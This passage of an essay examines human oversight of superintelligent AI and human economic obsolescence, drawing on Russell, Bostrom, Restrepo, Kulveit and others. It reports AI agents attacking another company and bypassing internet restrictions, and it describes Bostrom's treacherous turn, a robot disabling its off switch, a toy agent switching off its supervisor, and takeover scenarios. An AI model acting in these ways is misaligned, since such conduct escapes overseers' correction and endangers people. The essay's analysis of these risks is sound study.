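If the assistant always asks before running the code, the woman does best to refuse when she has the old system and agree when she has the new one, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, because old code is worth 3 on the old system, where she would have refused it. So even an assistant that shares her goals completely and knows she is perfectly rational sometimes has reason to bypass her.

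Garber and colleagues also prove that the machine can always defer to the human without loss when the human has all the machine's information, and never needs to defer when it has all the human's information. Superintelligence moves the relationship towards the second case. Giving the human more information doesn't reliably reverse this, because in some of their examples the machine defers less when the human is better informed.

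One result is more encouraging. If the machine can tell the human everything it has observed, she can make every decision without anyone being worse off. If she can also tell the machine everything, either could decide equally well, and people could set a rule for who decides. But the model assumes that she takes in the messages perfectly and that consulting her has no drawbacks, and neither is true of the slow chief executive.

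### Pressure to delegate

If consulting people is slow, whoever stops doing it gains an advantage. Suppose two banks use equally good trading systems, and only one requires a person to approve each trade. The bank that requires approval may avoid a few bad trades, but it will miss many good ones. Seeing the other bank make more money could be enough for its managers to drop the approval step, even if they don't believe that machines should be in charge.

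Armies face the same choice with more at stake. A general who reviews every decision could lose to one who doesn't. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) write in *Superintelligence Strategy* that carefully integrating AI into command and control is increasingly essential for military strength. They also call keeping meaningful human control over such systems a "wicked problem", meaning that its requirements are ambiguous and technical fixes alone can't solve it.

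AI companies face competitive pressure too. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Semafor reported the change under the headline "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development".

Better machine design would not remove this competitive pressure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making a robot more willing to defer to humans can make it less useful, so buyers may prefer machines that defer less. Rules that bind every competitor would help, because no company would then lose business to a less careful rival.

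### Checking the work

Overseers don't have to be able to do a job to check it. Someone who can't solve a sudoku can still confirm that a solution is correct. Computers can also do some of the checking. According to Russell, by 2022 engineers routinely used automated reasoning to verify chip designs before production, and applied it to software and security protocols before high-stakes use.

Checking a machine's work is effective when people can state exactly what counts as correct. Engineers can check a chip against its specification, but a national budget has no equivalent. A minister can confirm that the columns add up, but she might have to wait ten years to learn whether the budget was wise, and her adviser would have written ten more by then. The easier checks also tend to test whether the machine did what someone asked, and Russell's main worry was that people ask for the wrong thing.

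Other machines could help close the gap. In the second row of the hotel table, Harriet lost the decision because she erred 10% of the time and the limit was 4%. With an AI assistant that cut her errors to 3%, she would get the decision back. People could extend the idea by having one AI system check a slightly more capable one, which then checks one more capable still.

The helper must already be trustworthy, and its mistakes must differ from those of the system it checks. Two systems trained on the same data may make the same mistakes, in which case their agreement proves little. If the helper gains all the information Harriet has, the result of Garber and colleagues applies to it too. The two machines could then make the decision just as well without her, and she would still benefit from the oversight but no longer provide it.

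### Setting goals without supervising

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, thinks the demand for constant supervision is mistaken. People often manage cleverer employees by giving them goals. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed a machine with a hard-wired component that scores possible outcomes and that training can't alter. He has since called this approach "objective-driven" AI, meaning that the system can act only to fulfil the objectives people give it, within built-in guardrails.

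*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that people can lose control at a lower level while keeping it at a higher one. A finance minister may no longer understand the tax tables, but if she can choose between lower taxes and better hospitals and get what she chose, she still controls something important.

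Chin and colleagues, however, list four requirements for control, and setting goals is only part of the first. People must also be able to change their goals later. The other three requirements are a working loop of observing, deciding and intervening; enough capacity to deal with obstacles; and subordinates whose goals are sufficiently aligned with theirs. A chief executive can delegate the daily work because she can read the accounts and dismiss a manager who ignores her. When LeCun compares AI to clever employees, he assumes that the machine would be as easy to dismiss.

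LeCun and Russell also differ on how a machine should treat human instructions. Russell's machine treats an instruction as evidence of what the person wants, so it needs fewer instructions as it learns. LeCun's machine treats the instruction as its goal, so people keep the role of setting goals however well the machine knows their preferences. But this brings back the Midas problem, in which a machine does what it was told with disastrous results. The guardrails would have to rule out every disastrous way of following an instruction, and Russell doubts that people can write rules without loopholes.

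### Stopping

Institutions could also halt development before the gap becomes too wide, and some companies paused in 2026. From 11 to 13 July that year, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its "OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report" (August 2026).

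OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in "OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face" (August 2026). Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's "Path to Astra" (September 2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it explained in "Improving our alignment and security efforts" (August 2026).

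Another halt followed in September, when OpenAI paused training of its latest models. Press Trust of India, in "OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs", attributed the pause to an agent that got past restrictions on its internet access on 20 September. The Associated Press, in "OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites", linked it to incidents earlier in the summer and reported that OpenAI would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters in "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports" (September 2026).

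These decisions are evidence against the view that humans have already lost control, or that companies always yield to commercial pressure. Managers at OpenAI gave up time and a product launch because of what tests and incidents had shown. But only a few company executives made these decisions, and they acted after their agents had attacked another company. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to trace it to its own systems, a delay that would matter much more with faster and more capable agents.

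Stopping also does not make a model safe by itself, but it gives researchers time, which is useful if they can find a remedy. OpenAI's first pause was brief, and the company began releasing its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, six days after it restarted the large training run. The second pause did not stop other companies, and Google announced a new model on 30 September (9to5Google, "Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model").

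Hendrycks and colleagues argued in 2025 that voluntary pauses could not change the race between governments for military advantage. They expect states instead to threaten to sabotage any rival project that seems close to dominance. Such threats could stop a developer who would never stop voluntarily, but they risk a war. Like every other way of stopping a project, sabotage also works only on projects that people can still disable. The events of 2026 show that people can halt the training of systems well short of superintelligence, but they can't show whether people could halt a superintelligence that had reason to prevent it.

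### Hinton's alternative

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, doubts that people can stay in charge by keeping a more intelligent machine submissive. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said the only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. The baby gets its way because its mother cares about it, and Hinton wants developers to build something like maternal instincts into AI. LeCun replied that this was a simplified version of his own proposal, and suggested that designers build in drives including submission to humans and empathy.

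Care has an advantage over Russell's kind of deference because it need not fade as the machine learns more about what humans want. A mother keeps looking after her baby even when she knows exactly what it wants, but she doesn't let the baby decide where the family lives. If Hinton's plan worked, humans would be safe and cared for, with some influence over their carers, but they would have given up the final decision on anything important, leaving them in a much weaker position than they would have under the control thesis.

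Nobody knows how to build such care, and a simple version may not be enough. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes a toy model in which the learning system is the child and its supervisor is the mother, whereas in Hinton's comparison the AI is the mother. The child gets one reward for care and another for its own activity, and it can switch the mother off to stop her from interrupting that activity. In the model's training world, it does so if the reward for care is less than about 82% of the reward for its own activity. In simulations with a high reward for its own activity, the child often switched off a mother who stopped it, but almost never one who corrected it. For care to protect the supervisor reliably in this model, its reward would have to grow with whatever else the child stood to gain.

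## How Bostrom's arguments lead to human obsolescence

Bostrom has written for more than twenty years about how humans might lose their place, and has given several reasons to expect it. Human workers might come to cost more than machines, competition might wipe out anyone who spends resources on anything except competing, or a single machine might grow powerful enough to take everything. These arguments have different premises and describe threats to different roles, so a good answer to one can leave the others unanswered.

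### Horses

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compares human workers to horses in the chapter on "multipolar" scenarios, in which there are many AI systems and none is dominant. Carriages and ploughs made horses more productive, which kept them in demand, but cars and tractors later replaced them and demand collapsed. He puts the number of horses in the United States at about 26 million in 1915 and 2 million in the early 1950s. The 1915 figure seems to include mules, and the low point in farm statistics is nearer to 1960, but the number fell by about nine-tenths either way.

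For the same thing to happen to people, machines would have to do virtually every job, and they would have to be cheap to run and quick to copy. An employer who can rent a machine for a dollar a day won't pay a person more than that. In an ordinary boom, employers who run short of workers bid up wages, because new workers take about twenty years to grow up. If software could do the work, employers would make more copies instead. Bostrom expects wages would then fall to the cost of running the machine, which he thinks would be far below what a person needs to live on.

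Bostrom allows that some demand for humans might remain. When he wrote, the US horse population had recovered to almost 10 million, mostly because people had grown rich enough to ride for fun. Future customers might likewise prefer human athletes, artists, lovers and even leaders to machines that perform better. A concert audience, for example, might want to know that the pianist can feel the music. Bostrom doesn't know how common such preferences would be, and he suspects people might drop them if the machines were good enough.

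The other exception is ownership, since humans, unlike horses, can own capital. Bostrom starts from the historical pattern that workers receive roughly 70% of the world's income and owners of capital roughly 30%. If AI counts as capital and replaces workers completely, the owners' share approaches 100% of a far larger total. Humans could then earn no wages and still be immensely rich, provided they kept what they owned. On this argument, people would lose their role as workers, including as overseers of machines, but would remain owners and beneficiaries.

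### Comparative advantage

Noah Smith (2024) argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that people could have good jobs even if machines were better at all of them. Smith, an economist who writes the blog Noahpinion, relies on comparative advantage, which means being good at something relative to the other things you could be doing. He borrows a textbook example of a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary. The venture capitalist still pays the secretary to type, because typing would take time he could spend making deals.

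Suppose an AI takes the venture capitalist's place, and an hour of its time produces either $1,000 worth of research or 20 letters, while a human writes one letter an hour. Each letter the AI writes then costs $50 in lost research. An employer would therefore pay a human up to $50 an hour to write letters, even though the AI writes them twenty times as fast.

Now suppose the employer can buy another hour of AI time for $1. That hour yields 20 letters without taking any time from research, so the human can charge at most 5 cents per letter. She writes as well as she did before, and letters are still her comparative advantage, but her maximum wage has fallen by a factor of a thousand because AI time has become cheap.

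When Smith reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* two years later, he stressed that he had only called good jobs possible, and that they depend on some limit that applies to AI and not to people. Computing power is such a limit because brains don't run on chips, but energy and land are not, because people need them too. Smith argues that horses lost out because they competed with motor vehicles for urban land and for the human effort of looking after them. He worries that the owners of AI could likewise bid up the price of energy until ordinary people couldn't afford food. Agribusiness already uses most of the water in the Colorado River, and nearby households sometimes go short.

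He expects governments to prevent the worst of this, and he doubts that energy is the only limit on AI. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, according to a rule of thumb called Rock's Law, while energy prices have changed little. This suggests chips will stay scarce for reasons other than energy.

Smith is less convincing when he answers readers who expect compute to become extremely cheap. He says that abundant AI makes society richer, a richer society wants more AI, and the cost of diverting AI from its best use therefore rises without limit. But the letter-writer's wage depends on the value of the last hour of AI time that anyone buys. If suppliers can keep adding hours at $1 each, they will do so until the last one is worth about $1, however valuable the earlier ones were. More demand raises the price only where supply can't keep up.

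*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI* argues more broadly that the simplifying assumptions behind comparative advantage break down in situations this far from the ones economists had in mind. According to *On comparative advantage and AGI*, no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above any particular level. *Why I'm worried about job loss* likewise treats comparative advantage as compatible with a collapse in wages. The letter-writer earning 5 cents an hour still has a comparative advantage but can't afford lunch.

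### Wages once machines can do everything

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, works out where wages would settle. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as knowing how to do every kind of useful work with compute, even if some of it would take too much compute to be worth doing that way. He also assumes that compute keeps growing without limit.

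His model divides work into "bottleneck" and "supplementary" work. The economy can't keep growing unless bottleneck work, such as producing food or energy, either grows with it or becomes infinitely valuable. It can grow without more supplementary work, which might include crafts, hospitality and, he suggests, academic economics.

If humans and machines specialised, as trading countries do, the tasks left to humans could hold back the economy. If machines did all the science and people grew all the food, science would expand with the supply of compute, but the harvest would be limited by the human workforce, and the food shortage would hold back everything else. The economy would do better if machines farmed too. By this reasoning, machines eventually take on every bottleneck task, and people either work alongside them or do supplementary work that isn't worth automating.

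A worker who competes with machines then earns

W = A × CEU

CEU, or compute-equivalent units, is the amount of compute needed to replicate a worker's most demanding work, and A is the extra output that one more unit of compute produces. If replicating an hour of a carpenter's work takes 500 units and each unit adds 4 cents of output, she earns $20 an hour. She still earns $20 when the economy is a thousand times larger. People in supplementary work that nobody automates earn less than their compute-equivalent, because a machine would replace them at any higher wage.

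Labour's share of income therefore shrinks towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second for a human brain, and a long-run ceiling of 10^54 for the whole economy's computers. Even at the higher estimate, eight billion brains would supply less than one part in 10^26 of the total. But the world's computers today perform about 10^21 operations a second, which on the same figures equals between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains. By that measure compute is still very scarce, which supports Smith's case for now, although an AI may need far fewer operations than a brain to do a particular job.

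Restrepo also argues that workers' total wages never fall below the pre-AGI level. One worker in a hundred could, in principle, move to a zone without AGI and carry on as before. If those workers produced more there than they earned outside, the economy could raise its output by sending them. A competitive economy would already have done this, so they must earn at least as much outside the zone as they would produce in it.

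The guarantee depends on the zone having enough land and energy, which the AGI economy would also use, and Restrepo concedes that his argument fails if these are scarce. Nor does he guarantee today's wages, because computers do no work in his pre-AGI economy.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, show how far wages could fall from a more familiar starting point. In their model, human work consists of many small tasks of differing complexity, and machines master the simpler ones first. The outcome depends on whether machines ever reach the end of the list, and on whether investment in new capital keeps pace with automation. They simulate four cases:

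| Scenario | What machines take over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | About 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise along with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do everything |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, with a long tail left over | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

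Their starting values imply a wage of about 1.40 units of output. Full automation lowers the wage by almost two-thirds, to 0.50, where it stays while the economy grows by 18% a year.

This is consistent with Restrepo's guarantee, because a worker in Korinek and Suh's model would also earn 0.50 in an economy with no automation. People at the start of the simulation earn more because machines do part of the work and leave them the rest, which makes their labour scarce. Once machines can do the rest too, that premium disappears. Wages can therefore fall by two-thirds without dropping below the level of an economy that never had the machines. Bostrom's horses went through the same change, first working with ploughs and later competing with tractors.

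Workers could avoid obsolescence in some versions of the models. Korinek and Suh find that wages can rise forever if people always keep a large enough supply of tasks that machines can't do. But when they add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, that receives a tenth of income, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual case, and labour stops being scarce after 25 years. Societies could also reserve some jobs for humans. In Korinek and Suh's model, enough "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests and judges, could keep wages growing even when machines can do everything.

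*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers physical work, where tasks that people find easy can be very hard for machines. If compute stops growing, a high cost of automation may be enough to keep people employed. If compute grows forever, people stay employed only if at least one essential physical task is impossible to automate at any price. Song's scenario assumes that no such task exists.

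*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) instead places the bottleneck in the cost of having humans verify what machines produce. If companies expand the work of AI agents faster than people can check it, the economy fills up with "counterfeit utility", output that only looks useful and erodes the capital stock. Human overseers therefore have economic value, at least while they can tell good work from bad.

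None of these economists refutes Bostrom's argument about labour. Restrepo's formula is close to Bostrom's claim that wages fall to the cost of the machine substitute. Whether people could live on those wages depends on the prices of compute, energy and food, which no model can predict decades in advance. Smith, commenting on Korinek and Suh, says that people "never become obsolete" because wages don't fall to zero, which is true in the sense that someone would still pay them something.

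### Competition and what people value

Bostrom makes a different argument in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), where he questions the comforting idea that evolution leads towards beings worth caring about. People spend a lot of effort on humour, love, games, art, sport and friendship. He calls agents who value such things for their own sake "eudaemonic". Their rivals put all their effort into surviving, growing and copying themselves.

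Humans presumably evolved these habits because they were once useful. An elaborate dance, for example, shows a potential partner that the dancer is healthy and has energy to spare. But if future minds could inspect one another directly, they could prove their quality using fewer resources, and dancing would be wasteful. Bostrom imagines a future with digital minds, some copied from human brains, that could multiply much faster than people.

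Eudaemonic agents, such as art lovers, can lose their economic lead just by reinvesting slightly less than others do, even if nobody attacks them or judges them inefficient. Suppose they own 99% of all wealth and reinvest nine-tenths of a 5% annual return, while the other agents reinvest all of it. The eudaemonic agents' wealth grows by 4.5% a year and the others' by 5%, so the others catch up after about 960 years. If digital economies earn 50% a year instead, catching up takes about 136 years.

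Bostrom imagines that even minds that multiply successfully might hand over one mental function after another to standard modules that perform it better, until nothing conscious remains. He returned to the idea in *Superintelligence*, where he called the resulting civilisation "a Disneyland without children" because it would have astonishing technology but nobody to enjoy it.

If this happened, people would eventually lose every role, including that of beneficiary, and so would any AI that spent resources on things it enjoyed, such as music. The argument assumes that agents differ in how much they reinvest, that they pass those habits on, and that they compete for limited resources under rules nobody can change. It fails if enjoying life doesn't put an agent at a disadvantage, perhaps because happy minds work better. The people who own nearly everything at the start also have centuries, or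 at least decades, to change the rules.

Bostrom thinks humans would need a "singleton" to control their own evolution, meaning a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level. A world government, for example, could tax agents who only multiply or subsidise those who do something worthwhile. A country that tried this alone would put its own population at a competitive disadvantage.

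### A machine with a decisive advantage

A singleton need not be a government. In the best-known argument of *Superintelligence*, one AI takes the position for itself. The premises are roughly these:

1. One AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, a technological or other lead big enough for complete world domination.
2. Its goals need not include human welfare, because almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.
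3. Whatever its goals are, it can usually achieve them better with more resources and with nobody able to stop it. This is the instrumental convergence thesis.

*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) treats the orthogonality thesis as central to Bostrom's case. The thesis conflicts with the hope of philosophers Derek Parfit and Peter Singer that good reasoning leads to moral insight. Russell agrees with Bostrom about instrumental convergence, which he illustrates with a coffee-fetching robot that disables its off switch.

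If Bostrom's arguments hold, a superintelligent machine could have reason to kill people, because they might interfere with its plans and their bodies are made of atoms it could use for something else. He fears rapid extinction, which would leave no human owners or workers. He adds that good behaviour in early tests would prove little, because a weak machine has reason to cooperate until it is strong enough not to. He calls the point at which it stops cooperating the "treacherous turn".

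The premise about a decisive advantage depends heavily on how fast AI improves. In Bostrom's account, an AI's rate of improvement equals the effort put into improving it, weighted by the quality of that effort, divided by the difficulty of improving it further. The effort may grow quickly once the AI starts to work on itself. If the AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days, its nearest rival might still be months behind. If the same change took decades, several projects would probably advance together, and the result would be more like the scenarios in which machines undercut human wages or outgrow anyone who spends time on activities such as dancing. A slow takeoff therefore weakens this argument and makes Bostrom's other two more relevant.

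Economic models differ on whether automation leads to runaway growth. Restrepo finds that automating science makes the economy grow faster but doesn't cause an explosion, because that would require explosive growth in compute. His model takes the growth of compute as given, so better machines can't speed up chip production. In Korinek and Suh's model, people can invest output in more capital, which machines then use to produce more, and enough automation can produce a growth "singularity", in which output takes off. Restrepo's result doesn't apply if AI can speed up chip-making and factory-building. Even without explosive growth, a developer a few months ahead might gain a military advantage that never showed up in the growth figures.

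### Unneeded in a good world

In *Deep Utopia*, Nick Bostrom (2024) supposes that people build superintelligence safely and use it well. Human labour still becomes obsolete, and Bostrom regards this as part of a good outcome.

Bostrom distinguishes two degrees of redundancy. In shallow redundancy, people no longer need to work for a living, but they still have things to do for themselves, such as exercising to stay fit and studying to learn. In deep redundancy, even these activities become unnecessary. A pill could keep people fit, a machine could put knowledge straight into their brains, and software could choose their clothes better than they can. A robot might even look after children more skilfully than their parents. Bostrom calls this condition "post-instrumental", because human effort serves no practical purpose.

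A retired minister is shallowly redundant because she no longer has a job but can still get up early to train for a marathon. Under deep redundancy, her only reason to run would be that she liked running.

Bostrom thinks people would still have a good deal left. They could feel pleasure, have rich experiences and do things for their own sake. They could also give themselves artificial purposes, as golfers do when they choose to get a ball into a hole with clubs instead of carrying it there. Some purposes wouldn't be artificial. If your friend wants you to sing at her wedding, a better singer can't do it for you, because she wants *you* to sing. Being better at a task doesn't qualify someone else for a role meant for a particular person, and Bostrom gave the same reason in 2014 for thinking that some customers might insist on human artists.

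The reviews on Bostrom's own website are mostly favorable, including a one-word endorsement from Elon Musk, "Yeah." The Economist's reviewer was more guarded, expecting an AI utopia to test these ideas, with "quite a lot" depending on the result.

Restrepo raises a harder problem for the golfers, although he wasn't reviewing the book. Work has given people an income and the sense that others would miss them if they stopped. If half of humanity stopped working today, the economy would collapse, whereas in his AGI economy living standards would barely change. Personal relationships can supply some of what work does, since the friend at the wedding would miss her singer. They are less likely to help someone who wanted to cure a disease, because even if she took up the research as a hobby, she would know that a machine had already found the cure.

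### Who builds it, and how soon

Bostrom's recent writing is more practical. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he examines a model in which private companies develop AGI under government rules and people worldwide can buy shares in them. He compares it with a secret national programme and an international laboratory like CERN, and sees advantages in using existing property and company law. The plan would make more people owners, which matters a great deal if wages collapse, but people without savings would still need someone to give them shares.

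*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) asks how long people should wait. Bostrom likens building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, because everyone alive will die of something if medicine stays as it is. In a simple version of the calculation, people have 40 years left on average, and successful superintelligence would extend that to about 1,400 by removing the effects of ageing. Going ahead then raises average life expectancy as long as

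(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

where p is the probability that everyone dies. The inequality holds for any p below about 97%. Bostrom's fuller models allow for safety research, which makes waiting more attractive. For many assumptions they favour developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

The calculation includes only people who are already alive, so it leaves out the future generations that extinction would prevent. Someone who cares about those generations would accept a far smaller risk. The calculation also measures only years of life, and people who live to 1,400 could be completely redundant for most of that time. Someone who believed that no rational order would keep humans around would also have little reason to expect 1,400 years of life, even under a successful superintelligence.

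### Those who welcome a successor

Some writers would accept, or even prefer, a future that belongs to machines. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described them as humanity's children and expected them to inherit the world. The philosopher Derek Shiller went further, arguing in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) that if people could create artificial beings with much better lives than their own, they should arrange their own extinction and leave the planet's resources to those beings.

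Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, considers succession inevitable. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that no authority can make humanity act as one, that researchers will eventually understand intelligence and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He thinks people should consider taking pride in this, as they might in their children's achievements.

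Bostrom's Disneyland is a serious problem for this view. Shiller's argument works only if the successors have good lives, but competition might produce successors that have no experiences. Nobody yet has a reliable test for machine consciousness, so people could hand over the planet without knowing whether their successors were conscious. Sutton's prediction could come true even if they weren't, but it would be much harder to celebrate.

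### What Bostrom doesn't claim

None of Bostrom's arguments very closely matches Song's description of a rational order that discards its slower component. The argument about horses comes nearest, because it depends on machines being better and cheaper. But it is about wages, and Bostrom makes exceptions for owners and for customers who want a human. He also lists leaders among the jobs that people might reserve for humans. So the 2014 book doesn't assume that performance alone decides who holds a role, which is the assumption Song attacks.

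In the argument about evolution, no rational order decides whether to retain humans. Each agent pursues its own growth, and the result might horrify all of them. When one AI takes over, its goals determine what happens to people, and their slowness only explains why they can't prevent it. An AI with the goal of human flourishing would keep people however many mistakes they made, but being quick wouldn't save them from an AI that had another use for their atoms.

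Only this last argument needs a single machine that decides everything, though Song reads that assumption into the whole thesis. Wages can collapse in a market with many competing AI systems, and so can the population of beings who enjoy themselves. Bostrom's evolutionary argument depends on such competition.

Sutton fits Song's description better than Bostrom does, because Sutton expects power to go to whoever is most intelligent. Bostrom thinks the roles people lose depend on the price of compute, who owns it, whether anyone can restrain competition, and the goals of the most powerful machine.

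## Whether people can keep their place when they are no longer needed

When the finance minister retires, she stops writing budgets and advising people, but she keeps her pension, house and shares. Nobody takes them away on the ground that a younger person would use them better. If machines push wages below what people can live on, as they do in Bostrom's argument about horses, nearly everyone who owns anything will be in her position. How secure they are will depend on whether the reason her property is safe today would still hold in an economy that had no use for human work.

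### Relying on law

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people should care less about what AI systems want than about whether those systems obey the same law as everyone else. In 2009 he compared future robots to the inhabitants of a country you have to move to. Most people choosing a country would ask whether they could sell their skills there, what things cost, and whether thieves would leave them alone, rather than read a survey of its citizens' values. Someone retiring there could ignore the question about skills. Hanson thinks humanity will be like that retiree once robots are vastly more capable. People would have little to sell, but the economy would be so rich that income from their property would keep them comfortable.

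Robots would also need law, to settle disputes with one another about contracts and property. If they used the same law that protects human owners, a robot that seized a human's house would be breaking a rule that protected its own property.

This works only if it is hard to take the law's protection away from people while keeping it for everyone else. Legal systems have often excluded one group while still protecting others. Until the late nineteenth century, English law gave a husband control of most of his wife's property, and this did not make contracts between men less secure.

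Machines might also have less use for general rules. *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), a lecture at the University of Oxford, started from the idea that people value law because they can process only so much information, are biased, and find it hard to coordinate in large numbers. If machines without these limitations could settle each dispute on its merits, they might drop the general rules that happened to protect humans.

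Another reply to Hanson, *How do you tell what a superhuman AI’s values are?*, accepts that law may matter more than shared values between two self-interested people, but argues that an AI that wanted people to have what they want would in principle be far better for them than one that merely traded with them. Hanson could agree and still prefer to rely on law, since courts already exist and nobody yet knows how to build such an AI.

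*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) summarises a proposal by the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein to give AI systems the right to make contracts and hold property. An AI without these rights has no assurance that people will pay it or leave it running after it has done its part. The rights would make repeated trade possible, so each side would lose future deals by attacking the other. But Salib and Goldstein exclude the most capable systems, which "may simply not need anything from humans". Their proposal could keep the peace for as long as people have something to sell, but it leaves open what happens afterwards.

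In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), Matthew Barnett is more hopeful about that later period. He argues that an AI that no longer needs humans has less reason to harm them. A plantation owner with machines to pick his cotton gains nothing by forcing people to pick it. Satisfying people would also take few resources if all they want is to consume, so an AI with limited goals could easily leave them alone. But the AI may still want resources that people use, just as the plantation owner may still want the land where his former workers live.

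### Whether AI's gain has to be people's loss

Bales (2024) argues in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that machines can gain power without people losing it, because there are two kinds of power. "Power-over" is the ability to make someone do what she otherwise wouldn't do. If one party has it illegitimately, the other is worse off by definition. "Power-to" is the ability to do a wide range of things, and one party can gain it without taking it from anyone else. For example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes rich, and her patients can do more than before. The usual arguments that AI will seek power, such as Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, are about power-to, so they don't show by themselves that people will lose anything.

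Bales then distinguishes three ways in which people could still lose. Domination means that AI systems use illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation means that people can no longer build good lives for themselves, perhaps because they can't get food or shelter. Disenfranchisement means that humanity no longer influences where civilisation goes. People could be disenfranchised without being dominated or incapacitated. In one of Bales's examples, people keep most of Earth and flourish there, while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy and never consult them.

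An AI might seek power over people because it could use their labour or because they could switch it off. But a weak AI can't overpower people, and a strong enough one has little to gain from their work or to fear from their anger. Domination is likely only between these extremes, in what Bales calls a "Goldilocks zone". Bales is unsure that this zone exists, since any AI able to overpower humanity might already be too strong to need to.

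Even within the zone, the AI might gain more from trade than from war. War is expensive, and people would fight back with whatever AI systems they still controlled or could win as allies. Countries often find it cheaper to buy another country's products than to conquer it, and trade gives both sides a reason to avoid war. People employed by a rich AI could keep plenty of control over their own lives, although critics of international lending point out that economic power can also be a means of control.

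Bales's reasoning supports Barnett on domination. It does not extend to land and energy, because an AI can take these from people without wanting to control anyone, and the Goldilocks zone then makes no difference. The risk depends mostly on what Bales calls the scope of the AI's goals. An AI that has to advise on one share purchase within the next minute needs very few resources, while one that aims to make as much money as possible, forever and by any means, could use every resource there is. Bales thinks people would be in serious danger if AI systems had such goals and abilities far beyond human ones, but he considers the existing arguments for both conditions speculative.

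### How institutions could stop serving people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose influence even if AI systems don't want anything. They say economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company, and partly because these systems can't run without people. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason may matter more, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society that could run without them.

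Most people have money to spend because someone needs their work. Wages and other payments for labour make up about 60% of US output, and consumer spending about 70%. If machines do the work, workers lose that income, and businesses have less reason to make what workers want. This can happen without any manager wanting it, because companies face the same pressure to delegate as the two banks with trading systems. Young people who expect machines to take over a profession have less reason to train for it, which leaves employers with even fewer people to hire.

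Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In the milder one, people get richer through shares or government payments, but most economic activity serves purposes unrelated to them. In the more severe one, machines outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, much as Smith feared, though entertainment might be almost free.

Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this need pushed states to become more responsive to their citizens. A government that wants a skilled workforce has to pay for schools, and one that wants a motivated army has to treat its soldiers' families reasonably well. Even a dictator needs obedient police officers, and they may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. Machines could do the policing and generate the revenue, and a government that relied on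 them would have less to fear from its citizens and less reason to please them.

Something similar already happens in "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and depend little on taxing their people. These states tend to be less accountable because the government can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and citizens who pay no tax take less part in politics.

In culture, the argument is that AI removes a limit on harmful ideas. Ideas could once survive only in human minds or in things that people made and kept. Harmful ones could do great damage, but a belief that destroyed the communities holding it usually disappeared with them. AI systems can now write and pass on ideas themselves. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody, sometimes hostile personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations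 with it, newspapers wrote about it, and this material became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could bring out a similar personality in Llama 3.1, another company's model. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because AI models could easily reproduce it.

People might hope to use one social system, such as government, to correct another, such as the economy. Suppose machines take all the jobs, and the government taxes their owners and pays everyone an income. Nobody starves, but citizens now depend on the government for their income, and it no longer depends on them for revenue. If it later cuts the payments, they can't go on strike. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people now rely on the government continuing to serve them. Meanwhile, companies that profit from automation can spend some of their profits lobbying for favorable laws,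 which increase their profits and fund more lobbying.

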